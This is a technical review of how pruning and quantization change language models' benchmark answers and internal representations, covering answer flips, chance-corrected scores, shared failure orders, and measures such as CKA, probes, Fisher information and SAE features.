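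When memory is limited, engineers often have to choose between a large model with few bits per parameter and a smaller one with more. A model with 4 billion 16-bit parameters takes up as much space as one with 16 billion 4-bit parameters. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, compared such options using Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with weights stored in 2 to 8 bits or at full precision. Accuracy rose with the total number of bits, but the models' uncertainty best separated right answers from wrong ones at moderate sizes and 4 bits. The study included no model between 8 and 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear exactly where this peak lies.

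### Training and design can look like an effect of size

Kumar and colleagues (2024) and Ouyang and colleagues (2024) concluded that quantization does more harm to models trained on more data. If so, comparing larger and smaller models would require matching the amount of training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that those studies confused the effect of more data with the effect of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

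Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized hundreds of saved copies of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error from 4-bit quantization stayed roughly constant while the model trained on trillions of tokens at a fixed learning rate. The error rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate near the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer's team also trained their own 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had fallen, these models had similar quantization errors regardless of how much data they were trained on.

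In these experiments, higher learning rates reduced quantization error, sometimes with no loss in ordinary performance. Averaging several saved copies of a model also reduced the error. The researchers link both effects to a flatter loss landscape, in which small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Developers commonly use lower learning rates for larger models, so differences between sizes within one family may partly be due to learning rate.

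Architecture also affects how much damage a model can absorb. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer models with and without residual connections. The models with these connections developed a few extreme activation values, which make it hard to choose a rounding scale that suits the rest. The models without them performed slightly worse at full precision but kept much more of their accuracy with activations rounded to few bits. Residual connections, which help a model survive a missing layer, can therefore also make it more vulnerable to rounding.

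### What size can predict

A larger model can lose less of its score from compression than a smaller one, even if it restores a smaller share of what it loses internally. Suppose pruning removes 1 logit of useful signal from a small model, which recovers 80% of it, and 0.2 logits from a large model, which recovers 30%. The output then falls by 0.20 logits in the small model and 0.14 in the large one. The large model does better because pruning removed less of its signal.

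This could reconcile the 4-bit results of Cheng and colleagues with those of Gupta and colleagues, but nobody has measured both quantities in the same models. Rounding the retrieval heads of Pythia-1.4B and 2.8B to 4 bits never produced a deficit of 0.5 logits, even when Gupta and colleagues rounded 170 heads in the larger model. This is one sign that the initial damage varies.

A larger model will probably lose less from 4-bit quantization than a smaller one from the same family. For pruning, the effect of size differs between families and depends heavily on the method. Size alone is a poor predictor of damage when the models come from different families.

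These results don't support a confident prediction for frontier models in either direction. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters in the pruning studies, 70 billion in the quantization comparison and 12 billion in the measurements of repair. Most of the models were dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Sengupta and colleagues found that their formula fit GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, but they tested only one such model. Developers of closed models would have to run these tests themselves, because measuring a head's deficit requires access to the weights.

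## What do benchmark scores miss in a pruned or quantized model?

A compressed model's benchmark score can stay about the same while many of its individual answers change. The score also depends on the answer format, because a model may pick the right answer from a list but fail to write it without the list. More detailed tests of the output can catch many of these losses without any examination of the model's internals, but they require either the original model or an answer key.

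### Answers that change while accuracy holds

*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft, popularized the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The flip figure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another.

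On a four-option question, a right answer can become wrong in three ways but a wrong answer can become right in only one, so it is odd that the gains and losses nearly cancel. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-2-70B's average margin was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit quantization method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

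Suppose a model with these rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Quantization changes 30 of the right answers and 53 of the wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains about 18 right answers. Accuracy then falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much two equally accurate models can differ. If both score 60%, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The paper's measurements are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a science test dropped from 74.1% to 62.8% with 8-bit weights, then barely changed as precision was reduced further to 4 bits. The mildest rounding is unlikely to have caused nearly all of the drop, so something else probably changed between the original and quantized runs.

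### How many of the changes come from quantization

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured how often answers change for reasons other than quantization. They used two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose one option from a fixed list. On 2,400 questions, they counted every change of option, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

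| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Server restart, software, batch size or low-level code, with the same weights | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| 4-bit quantization | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

A model's answers can change even when its weights stay the same, because computers round intermediate results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In both models, 4-bit quantization had a clearly larger effect than these rounding differences. The effect of 8-bit quantization was usually larger too, but in 3 of 32 comparisons it could not be distinguished from them.

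Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran a larger set of 31,275 questions. In one 4-bit version of the 27B model, 436 answers got worse and 430 got better, but the score showed only a net loss of six right answers.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, criticize Dutta and colleagues for overlooking the flips that occur without any compression. Their test, adapted from the statistician Quinn McNemar's 1947 test, uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If compression has not lowered accuracy, each of these flips is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With 60 losses and 40 gains, the chance of at least that many losses is 2.8%, which is fairly good evidence of harm. With 436 losses and 430 gains, it is about 43%, so there is no evidence that the 27B model became less accurate.

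Comparing answers question by question also makes the test more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues estimate that treating the two accuracy scores as independent would typically overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Their test can detect real drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 points, so a 1% drop need not be dismissed as negligible if the test set is large enough.

Even when overall accuracy holds, flips matter to anyone who relied on the answers that got worse.

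### From changed probabilities to changed answers

Many compression reports give a KL divergence instead of a count of changed answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found total variation easier to interpret. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.95 to 0.73 and that of "John" rises from 0.05 to 0.27, the total variation is (0.22 + 0.22)/2, or 0.22.

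Felicio compared 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of tokens whose top choice changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. This pattern is empirical, and the ratio fell to 0.91 for one new model on code.

The number of changed tokens is harder to estimate from KL divergence than from total variation. For small disturbances, KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance, so a few badly affected tokens can dominate the average. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models that had different original models and were tested on different texts, as they might be in separate reports. The model that had changed more tokens had the better KL divergence score in 11% of pairs and the better total variation score in 1%. When the original model and text were the same, this happened with KL divergence in only 0.2% of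 pairs.

Neither measure shows how much the changes affect accuracy. In Gemma-3-4B, two pruning methods changed nearly the same share of tokens on math problems. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other method, Wanda, raised it by 4.8 points.

### Choosing the right answer but failing to write it

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same questions in different formats. They used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages, with a passage to answer from in every prompt. The damage varied by language, with accuracy in written answers falling by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

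Experimenters asked a model the same questions in two formats, before and after pruning it. In one format, the model wrote a short answer. In the other, the experimenters took whichever of four options the model found most likely. For about 28% of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. The share was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

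In many of these cases, the right answer was still close to the top of the model's predictions. Its first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. For questions the intact model had already gotten wrong, the median rank was 17.

Wen and colleagues also drew ten random samples per question. Pruning cut accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always took the most likely token, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the accuracy lost to pruning in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points.

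These results show a real gap between the two formats, but they are weaker evidence that the model has kept its knowledge:

- **The passage may give away the answer.** The wrong options were answers to other questions, so most of them probably did not appear in the passage. A model could choose correctly by spotting the one option that did. The experimenters also tried wrong options with similar spelling, which changed little but doesn't rule this out.
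- **Some errors may be differences in wording.** Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but consistent with the first. The scoring looked for the reference text, so it counted the answer as wrong.

The gap also appeared in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, where 39% and 50% of the questions changed in this way. Among Qwen3 models, only the 8B and 14B models clearly showed it. In the smaller ones, pruning damaged multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as it damaged written answers, so a good multiple-choice score was more misleading for the larger models.

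### Correcting scores for chance

Scores from different question formats are also hard to compare because guessing helps more in some than in others. A model that guesses gets about 25% on four-option questions and close to zero when it has to write a number. A fall from 50% to 25% therefore removes all of a model's advantage over guessing on four-option questions, but only about half of it on questions that require a written number.

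In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Zhixiang Wang and Ulas Bagci correct for this with

corrected score = (damaged accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

A corrected score of 1 means the model has lost no accuracy, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. If chance is 25% and accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, the corrected score is (55 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 0.5.

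They applied this correction, or compared tasks within one answer format, to 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine of them, the reported difference shrank, vanished or reversed. For example, when Du and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B longer inputs, it lost 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of math problems with written answers, and 20.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Corrected for chance, it lost 48% of its above-chance score on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU, so MMLU was more fragile.

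The correction doesn't always reverse a ranking. In Li and colleagues' (2024) study of 3-bit models, the corrected loss was still larger on GSM8K than on MMLU, but for the smallest model the two were close, at 42% and 38%.

### One dial for seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged the models randomly in four ways: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing MLP neurons and removing layers. They also used two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and one quantization method, GPTQ. They registered their main predictions before collecting the data or measurements that would test them.

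The 16 tasks included adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and answering science questions. Each task had four formats: choosing among candidate answers, writing only the answer, writing it in JSON (a structured text format) and writing it twice with a comma in between.

Wang and Bagci describe all the results for one model and one kind of damage with

corrected score ≈ exp(−n × h)

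Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of one task in one format, which stays the same at every strength. The damage works like a single dial. Two imaginary tasks show the effect of turning it up:

| Damage strength h | Corrected score, n = 0.5 | Corrected score, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

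At a strength of 0.2, the two scores still average 0.79, although the score on the fragile task has fallen by a third.

Very different kinds of damage tended to make the same tasks fail early. Wang and Bagci compared how early each task failed, after separating the effect of the task from that of the format. Within a model, the median correlation between two kinds of random damage was 0.90. Under the three compression methods, tasks also failed in much the same order as under random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875. Without the four most extreme tasks, this fell to 0.73, still far above the correlation with shuffled task labels.

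Tasks also failed in a similar order in different models, with median correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 under the same random damage. This makes losses predictable. Wang and Bagci tested each compressed model on four tasks to estimate h, then predicted its accuracy on the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every task declines equally. Fragilities measured in other model families worked almost as well as the model's own.

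### What fails first

Three properties of a question predicted how early a model would fail it.

Wang and Bagci measure the **answer margin**, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong candidate in the intact model. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation between tasks. The intact model's accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of seven models, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain which tasks failed first.

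The likely reason, as with flips, is that an answer stays the same as long as the disturbance is smaller than its margin. In an exploratory analysis, fragility was roughly proportional to 1/margin², so halving the margin would make a task about four times as fragile.

Of the capitals a model knew when intact, it tended to lose the rarer ones first. A capital's survival had a correlation of 0.42 with how often it appeared together with its country in a large body of training text. The correlation with frequency was 0.38 for answers to science questions, but only 0.08 for looking up a code in the prompt, which required no stored fact.

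The capital's frequency mattered, but not the country's. This may explain why Wu and colleagues (2026), who grouped questions by how well known the subject was rather than the answer, found that compression spares knowledge about obscure subjects. Wang and Bagci did not reanalyze that data to check this explanation.

Tasks that required the model to write more were more fragile. Under random damage, writing the bare answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing among candidates, writing it in JSON was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice was about 8 times as fragile. The ratios were slightly smaller under compression. Much of the extra fragility came from the required format. When models failed to write an answer twice, 83% of the errors broke the template, and 79% of the outputs that broke it still contained the correct answer.

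When Wang and Bagci checked only whether the right answer appeared, whatever its form, writing the answer was still 1.45 times as fragile as choosing it from a set of options. This supports Wen and colleagues' main finding. Tasks such as naming capitals also included no passage in which the models could spot the right option.

### Where the shared order breaks down

Wang and Bagci's discussion names four preregistered tests that failed:

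- **Quantization in different models.** GPTQ followed each model's own random-damage order, but the order hardly agreed from one model to another. The median correlation was 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for each pruning method.
- **Long answers.** The experimenters compared noise with Wanda pruning on multi-step reasoning, code, instruction following and function calling. Only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position, short of the required 75%.
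- **A different chance level.** When the analysis set chance to zero for all written answers, choosing was more robust than writing in only five of eight models. The prediction required seven.
- **The size of the error.** The forecasts missed their target of 10 percentage points. That target may have been unrealistic, because two runs of the same random damage differed by a median of 11.7 points.

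The first two failures limit the result most. Developers often use quantized models for code and long reasoning, and the shared order does not reliably predict what those models lose.

### Few outward signs

Damaged models' short answers became less reliable with little outward sign. When a model had to write only the answer, its wrong answers were nearly always in the requested form. In an exploratory analysis, confidence, measured as the probability of the model's preferred candidate, also fell more slowly than accuracy, so low confidence is a poor warning of this kind of damage.

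Wang and Bagci then tested three signals that need no answer key. For each signal, they fitted a curve relating it to the loss of correct content in seven models, then used the curve to predict the loss in the eighth. An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and a negative R² means they were worse than predicting the average loss every time.

| Signal | R² on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Rise in broken templates when writing the answer twice | 0.383 |
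| Rise in perplexity on a fixed text | −0.880 |
| KL divergence from the intact model on that text | −0.153 |

The preregistered test required the template signal to reach 0.5, so it failed too. It is among several further failures in the paper's supplement.

This is consistent with Felicio's finding that KL divergence ranks compressed copies of one model correctly on one text, because Felicio counted changed tokens, while Wang and Bagci predicted lost ability in models that weren't used for the fit. Wang and Bagci did not test total variation or signals from inside the model. An engineer with only a damaged model's outputs and no answer key would have little basis for estimating the loss. A modest set of questions with known answers is much more informative, as the forecasts from four tasks show.

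### When the place of the damage matters

Wang and Bagci compare their results with semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and objects. Patients lose less familiar knowledge first and can recognize things they can no longer name. Their errors also tend toward familiar answers. The damaged language models showed a similar pattern. When they named the wrong capital, it was more common than the correct one in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The comparison concerns what disappears and in what order, and doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

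Most of the damage in these experiments was spread throughout the model, but Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They modeled their tests on aphasia, a loss of language ability that brain damage can cause. They zeroed 25% to 100% of the matrix in five models with about a billion parameters and collected 112,426 outputs. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used a text version of a clinical test to check each output for symptoms.

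Damage to attention layers caused symptoms in 57% of outputs and damage to MLP layers in 59%, but the kinds of symptoms differed. MLP damage produced more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage more often disrupted fluency and word forms. The difference was small on average, with a combined distance of 3.7 percentage points between the two symptom profiles, but it rose to 8.1 when the whole matrix was set to zero.

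The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while false starts and malformed words were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% of the way through had almost no effect on the symptoms.

Wang and Bagci found some evidence that the location of damage matters in their models too. When they removed a block of consecutive late layers, the order of failure matched the order under random noise less closely. The correlations were 0.53 and 0.54 in two models and −0.04 in a third. They could measure only three of the five models the test required, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The shared order may hold mainly for damage that is spread out.

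Roll and colleagues found large differences between the models and people with aphasia. Their human texts came from both people with aphasia and unimpaired speakers. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human texts. Difficulty finding words appeared in 0.3% of the models' outputs and 22.2% of the human texts. In a smaller set that human experts had labeled, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classical aphasia syndrome, while none of the 255 model outputs did.

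Differences in setup may explain why Roll and colleagues saw obvious loops while Wang and Bagci found few outward signs of damage. Roll and colleagues let small models write up to 80 tokens, and some of the damage they inflicted was severe. Two of their five models also lacked instruction tuning, and instruction tuning reduced the number of symptoms by 81%. Wang and Bagci studied instruction-tuned models and allowed at most 32 tokens.

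In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after removing a component from any single layer. They then damaged several layers at once by zeroing a quarter of the weights in one type of matrix at a time. Damage to one type of MLP matrix caused loops in 41% of outputs, while damage to the attention matrices that compute keys caused them in 2%.

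## Which internal measurements register the damage?

No single internal measurement registers every kind of damage. Scores that compare whole activation vectors take little compute and respond to widespread damage, but they can stay high when a model has lost or reversed one particular signal. Measuring the parts of a known circuit detects such changes, but researchers have mapped few circuits in enough detail. All of these measurements need access to a model's activations or weights, and most also need the intact model for comparison.

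### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the intact and damaged models' activations for the same input at the same layer. If the two vectors are a and b, then

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so it doesn't change when a signal becomes uniformly weaker.

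The largest values in two vectors dominate their cosine similarity. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, even though the second value has changed sign. Most language models have a few massive activations, so a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that the smaller values have been preserved.

The harmless rotation of the whole residual stream that Elhage and colleagues describe also lowers the score, so a low score does not always mean the model is damaged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to rotate one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible before comparing them.

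### CKA, and changes it can't detect

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the false alarm by comparing relations between inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed measuring how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, and then comparing the two patterns. Let X hold the intact model's activations, with one row per input, and let Y hold the damaged model's. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

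CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes CKA, which runs from 0 to 1, as the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables of pairwise similarities.

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions. The first holds the name that should come next (+2 for "Mary", −2 for "John"), and the second holds the tense (+1 for past, −1 for present). Four inputs cover all the combinations:

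(2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1)

Both columns already average zero. XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √(16² + 4²), or 16.49. If damage erases the tense, YᵀX and YᵀY both have 16 as their only nonzero entry, and CKA is 16² / (16.49 × 16), or 0.97. The table gives the scores for this and four other changes.

| Change to the activations | CKA | Average cosine similarity |
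|---|---|---|
| Tense erased | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Name erased | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Name reversed, so "Mary" becomes −2 and "John" +2 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 5 added to every name value | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| The two dimensions swapped, and later weights changed to match | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Swapping the dimensions is harmless, so CKA's perfect score is correct there. But reversing the names also gets a perfect score, although a later layer that still maps +2 to "Mary" would now give the wrong name every time. The four inputs stay the same distances apart in both cases. The only difference is whether the later weights changed to match, and CKA doesn't use the weights.

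Adding 5 to every name value makes all four inputs look like "Mary" to a later layer. CKA can't detect this either, because it subtracts the averages first. Zeroing massive activations, which are nearly constant across texts, can ruin a model, but removing a perfectly constant value would not change CKA at that layer. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) combines CKA with a measure of how far activations drift as a whole, which can detect such a shift.

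CKA also gives the most weight to the dimensions that vary most. If the name values had been ±10, erasing the tense would have left CKA above 0.9999.

CKA shows the same weakness in real models. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes an attempt to make LLaVA, a model that reads text and images, unlearn harmful responses by training it on text alone. The success rate of attacks that used images fell from 86% to 1%, but CKA for the visual inputs was still 0.95.

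The result also depends on how researchers apply CKA. When there are few inputs and many dimensions, even unrelated activations can score high, a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. The choice of layer affects both CKA and cosine similarity, as *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found for models after unlearning. Some variants of CKA, such as the one in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), correct other problems but still don't detect rotations or uniform scaling.

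### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For a question with two answers, it computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation and the researchers fit w and b to labeled examples. A positive score means one answer and a negative score means the other.

In the example above, a probe that reads the first dimension identifies the right person every time. After the reversal, the same probe, left frozen, is wrong every time, but a retrained one is right every time. Using both probes can show whether information has moved or been lost. The frozen probe tests whether the information is still where it used to be, and the retrained probe tests whether it is present in any form that a linear classifier can read.

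Neither kind of probe shows whether the model uses the information. Researchers also have to test a probe on new inputs, because a probe with 768 dimensions and fewer than 768 training examples can usually fit even random labels. For unlearning, they can compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on a retrained reference model.

The logit lens is a frozen probe that needs no training. It applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used it on 12 pruned copies of GPT-2 small. In eight copies, these predictions first became clearly worse than the intact model's at layer 6, and in none did this happen earlier. Because the output matrix is meant to read the last layer's output, the logit lens can miss information that an earlier layer stores in another form.

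### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. The usual simplified version gives each weight θ a separate value:

F = average of (∂ ln p / ∂θ)²

Here p is the probability of the correct token, and the average runs over many examples.

Suppose one weight adds directly to the lead of "Mary" over "John". If p is the probability of "Mary", the derivative of ln p with respect to the lead is 1 − p. With a lead of 3 logits, p is 0.953 and the squared derivative is 0.0022. With a lead of 1 logit, p is 0.731 and the squared derivative is 0.072, about 32 times as large. Fisher information therefore rises as the lead shrinks, even while accuracy stays at 100%. The change would also show up in p, which can be measured without access to the weights, but Fisher information gives a value for each weight, which can help locate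 the change.

Fisher information can also change when the model's function does not. In a simple linear network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output the same but cuts the doubled layer's Fisher information to a quarter. Xu and colleagues use Fisher information together with CKA to study unlearning. They warn that small changes near the logits can distort output scores while the underlying features stay intact.

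### Which features survive rounding?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that represents an activation using a few of its thousands of features, then rebuilds the activation from them. Many of these features correspond to concepts people can recognize.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran intact and rounded models on the same text and passed both sets of activations through the same frozen SAE. If x is a feature's activation in the intact model and y its activation in the rounded one, its score is the correlation across all tokens:

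c = covariance(x, y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

The analysis covers features active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the intact model. A feature "survives" if its correlation c is above 0.9, is "degraded" if c is between 0.5 and 0.9, and is "damaged" if c is below 0.5. A feature that fires at exactly half strength everywhere has a c of 1, because correlation ignores uniform scaling.

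The table shows the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and simple rounding to the nearest value.

| Bits | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

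At 7 bits, perplexity improved although 18.7% of the active features had degraded. At 6 bits, only 51.3% of the active features survived. When Duan remeasured perplexity with longer contexts, the 6-bit model also scored 3.5% better than the intact one.

These figures may not generalize far. The intact Gemma model had a perplexity of 459, or 46 with the longer contexts, while Pythia-70M, about thirty times smaller, scored 68 in the same study. Differences in how the two models split text into tokens are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Something in the set-up probably kept Gemma from working normally, so its improvement after rounding is weak evidence of what rounding does to a model that works well. The Pythia results are less dramatic. At 7 bits, perplexity rose by 2.3% and 13.7% of features degraded.

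The share of features that survive also depends heavily on the layer. With 6-bit weights, 62.4% of Pythia's features survived at layer 4, but 99.95% did at layer 2. At layer 4, lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 increases the surviving share to 80%, and raising it to 0.95 reduces the share to 44%.

Weak features were the most likely to change. When Duan sorted Gemma's features by their highest activation, 92% of the top quarter survived rounding to 6 bits, but only 5% of the bottom quarter did. Duan also pruned Gemma until its perplexity was close to the 6-bit model's, and 61.4% of features failed to survive, compared with 48.7% after rounding. The published overlap between the two groups implies that nearly every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. This resembles the shared order in which tasks fail, and both may occur because any disturbance removes weak signals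 first.

### Is a changed feature a lost function?

A feature whose correlation has fallen to 0.7 may still perform its function, because later layers might respond to it in nearly the same way. Or it may never have affected the output. Duan did not test either possibility and names doing so as the next step.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared the 100 features that best survived pruning with the 100 that survived worst. They set one feature at a time to zero and measured the KL divergence at the last token, averaged over 64 prompts. The two groups affected the output about equally. The share of features that survive therefore doesn't show how much function survives, and we can't assume that pruning destroyed only unimportant features. Later layers may have compensated for each removal, which would make every feature look less important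 than it was.

Borobia and colleagues measured feature survival differently from Duan. They trained a new SAE on each pruned model and counted a feature as surviving if the new SAE had a feature pointing in a similar direction. This method has a weak baseline, because only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched when they trained two SAEs on the same model, intact or pruned, from different random seeds. Between intact and lightly pruned models, 50% to 80% matched.

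Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that their method measures the effect of pruning. But they used one seed as the reference for comparing models, so the two SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which would also produce more matches. This could partly explain their finding that rare features survive best. An SAE updates a rare feature less often during training, so the feature may stay closer to its starting point. Shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because Duan used a frozen SAE and also found that frequently active features were more vulnerable.

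Their results also show that feature survival and perplexity can rank pruned models differently. When 30% of the weights were removed from Gemma 3 1B, Wanda preserved 66.9% of the features and gave a perplexity of 822, while deleting the smallest weights preserved 52.1% and gave a better perplexity of 333.

How well an existing SAE reconstructs the activations is an even less reliable guide. Gemma 3 1B collapsed after Wanda pruning removed half of its weights, with perplexity rising from 64 to 34,020. Yet an SAE trained on the intact model left only 2.4% of the variance in the pruned model's activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on such models, but good reconstruction is no evidence that the model still works. Reconstruction may stay good because a few very large values account for most of the variance.

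### A circuit removed or reversed

When researchers have already mapped a circuit, they can measure what each class of heads still contributes:

retained contribution = (direct contribution after damage / direct contribution before) × 100%

Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured this for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in their 12 pruned copies of GPT-2 small. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, choosing them at random or by the size of their weights, and did not retrain the models. The last column covers the name movers, which copy the correct name.

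| Removed | IOI accuracy | Logit difference | Perplexity | CKA | Retained contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 30% of neurons, smallest | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 | 0.70 | −30.8% |
| 30% of neurons, random | 35.6% | −0.90 | 102.1 | 0.83 | −8.5% |
| 30% of heads, smallest | 51.4% | 0.20 | 23.4 | 0.94 | 9.2% |
| 30% of heads, random | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 | 0.80 | −8.9% |
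| 50% of heads, smallest | 45.7% | −0.20 | 41.2 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 70% of heads, smallest | 47.9% | −0.11 | 83.8 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 70% of neurons, random | 47.9% | −0.04 | 1,126 | 0.65 | −1.2% |

The paper describes two failure modes, in which pruning either removes the circuit or reverses it. When the smallest 50% of heads are removed, the name movers, negative name movers and backups contribute exactly nothing, and the model is close to guessing. The reversal happened in the model that lost the smallest 30% of its neurons, where the name movers survived but came to favor the wrong name. One of them, head 9.6, gives 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one.

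The reversed model looked healthier than the one missing a random 30% of its heads when measured by perplexity on simple stories (74.6 versus 140.1), but it did much worse on IOI. The paper goes too far in saying that accuracy hides this failure. The reversed model's IOI accuracy was 17.7%, the lowest of all 12 pruned models and well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so testing the task directly revealed the reversal without any internal measurements.

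Removing the smallest 70% of heads and removing a random 70% of neurons each left the model with 47.9% accuracy, but the internal measurement points to different reasons. In the first case the name-mover heads were gone, while in the second they were intact but had almost stopped favoring either name.

CKA did better than perplexity in one respect, because the reversed model scored lowest of the four models with 30% removed. But a model that had lost all its name movers still scored 0.92, because these heads do only a small part of the network's computation.

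A negative retained contribution doesn't always mean harm. The negative name movers normally reduce the correct name's lead by 2.09 logits. In the reversed model they retained −23.0% of that effect, meaning they increased the lead by about 0.48 logits. The paper counts this as part of the failure, but it would also be expected from copy suppression, because these heads lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to output, and that was now the wrong name.

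The evidence has other limits:

- **One small model and one seed.** A different random draw could have removed different heads. Randomly removing 50% of the heads gave a perplexity of 140.7, almost the same as removing 30%, so the particular heads removed probably matter a lot.
- **An explanation that contradicts the method.** The paper attributes the reversal to removing the largest neurons, which it says encode names and positions. The method removes the neurons with the smallest input weights. The reversal is in the measurements, but its cause remains unexplained.
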